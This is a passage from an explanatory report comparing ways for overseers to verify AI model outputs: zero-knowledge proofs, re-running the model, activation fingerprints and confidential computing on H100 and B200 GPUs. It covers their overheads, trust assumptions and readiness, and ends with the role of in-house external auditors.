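Confidential computing hardly slows down the GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. In one test, producing a token took about 181 commands and was 2.4 times slower with confidential computing. When the GPU received all the commands as one package, producing a token was only 4% slower.

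Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so independent tests of the 1–3% figure would be useful. Neither paper tests whether the protection withstands an attack. Wang and colleagues had also turned off Secure Boot, one of the machine's security features.

An overseer who relies on confidential computing has to trust the chip makers and their keys. Chan and colleagues mention earlier attacks, such as Foreshadow, that extracted secrets from protected processors. Requiring confidential computing would also affect competition. Guo and colleagues note that only certain Nvidia GPUs support it, so developers who use Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips might have to redesign their systems.

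The next table compares the methods when a developer applies them to every output.

| Method | Additional computing or lost speed | Who needs the weights | Whom or what the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with zkGPT (GPT-2) | 1,560 times native execution | developer | the cryptography and the verifier program |
| Proof with Sable (Qwen3) | 41–50 times native execution | developer and verifier | the cryptography and the verifier program |
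| Running the model again | about 20–33% | developer and auditor | the auditor |
| Activation fingerprints | about 20–33%, plus data transfer | developer and auditor | the auditor, and that the model chose the text |
| Confidential computing, H100 | 18–21% | developer | the chip makers and the measured software |
| Confidential computing, B200 | 1–3% at best, 30–40% with standard software | developer | the chip makers and the measured software |

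### When a proof is still the better choice

A proof is most useful when the weights are secret and the two sides can't agree on an auditor or a chip. For instance, a developer may refuse to show its weights to a foreign government, so the government can't re-run the computation. Confidential computing doesn't solve the problem either, because the government may not trust chips whose keys belong to a company in the developer's country.

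Another option is to divide the computation among several parties so that none of them sees everything. Priveri, by Scaramuzza and colleagues, does this and adds hidden test inputs to catch cheating. They report a time of 22.1 seconds, apparently per token, for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the method is secure only if the parties don't secretly cooperate.

Proofs make more sense when many people want to check the same result, as with Ethereum blocks. Few people need to check an ordinary chat reply, but a published safety score may matter to thousands of customers and several governments.

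Scaramuzza and colleagues support full zero-knowledge proofs mainly for audits on demand, like the one of the bank's credit model, and accept that cheaper methods are enough in other cases. Allen and colleagues argue more generally that once AI agents act independently, developers will need ways to verify what their systems execute, in addition to safeguards inside the model. They include trusted hardware among these ways, so their argument doesn't require a proof for every output.

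### How ready the methods are

In September 2026, Ansari rated proofs of inference as requiring more research, meaning they were roughly five to ten years away. None of the four vendors in the study (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered them. Ansari rated confidential computing with signed measurements as "near-term", or two to three years away. Google and Amazon already sell protected machines, but none of the four vendors offers this protection through its ordinary interface for AI models. Ansari attributes this to business decisions, since the technology exists.

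The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person independently rated seven of the study's 20 methods and agreed on five. The rating for proofs may also understate how fast proving can be, because its academic sources tested small models or relied on simulations. None of them measured a prover for a large language model as fast as the one Solberg reports. But even at that speed, proving every answer would be far too expensive for a commercial chat service.

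Ansari and the supporters of proofs have different uses in mind, so they disagree less than it seems. A method can be practical for a bank's credit decisions even if it is years away from covering every answer a large commercial model gives.

The demands on AI developers in 2026 focus instead on outside auditors and evaluators who work inside the companies. Such evaluators could use the checks that need less computation without the weights leaving the building. They could rerun a random sample of answers on the company's own hardware, and the daily commitment would stop the company from changing its records after the sample was drawn. They could also judge whether a safety test is any good, which no proof of execution can do. The public would have to trust the evaluators, but the developer would avoid nearly all of the prover overhead.
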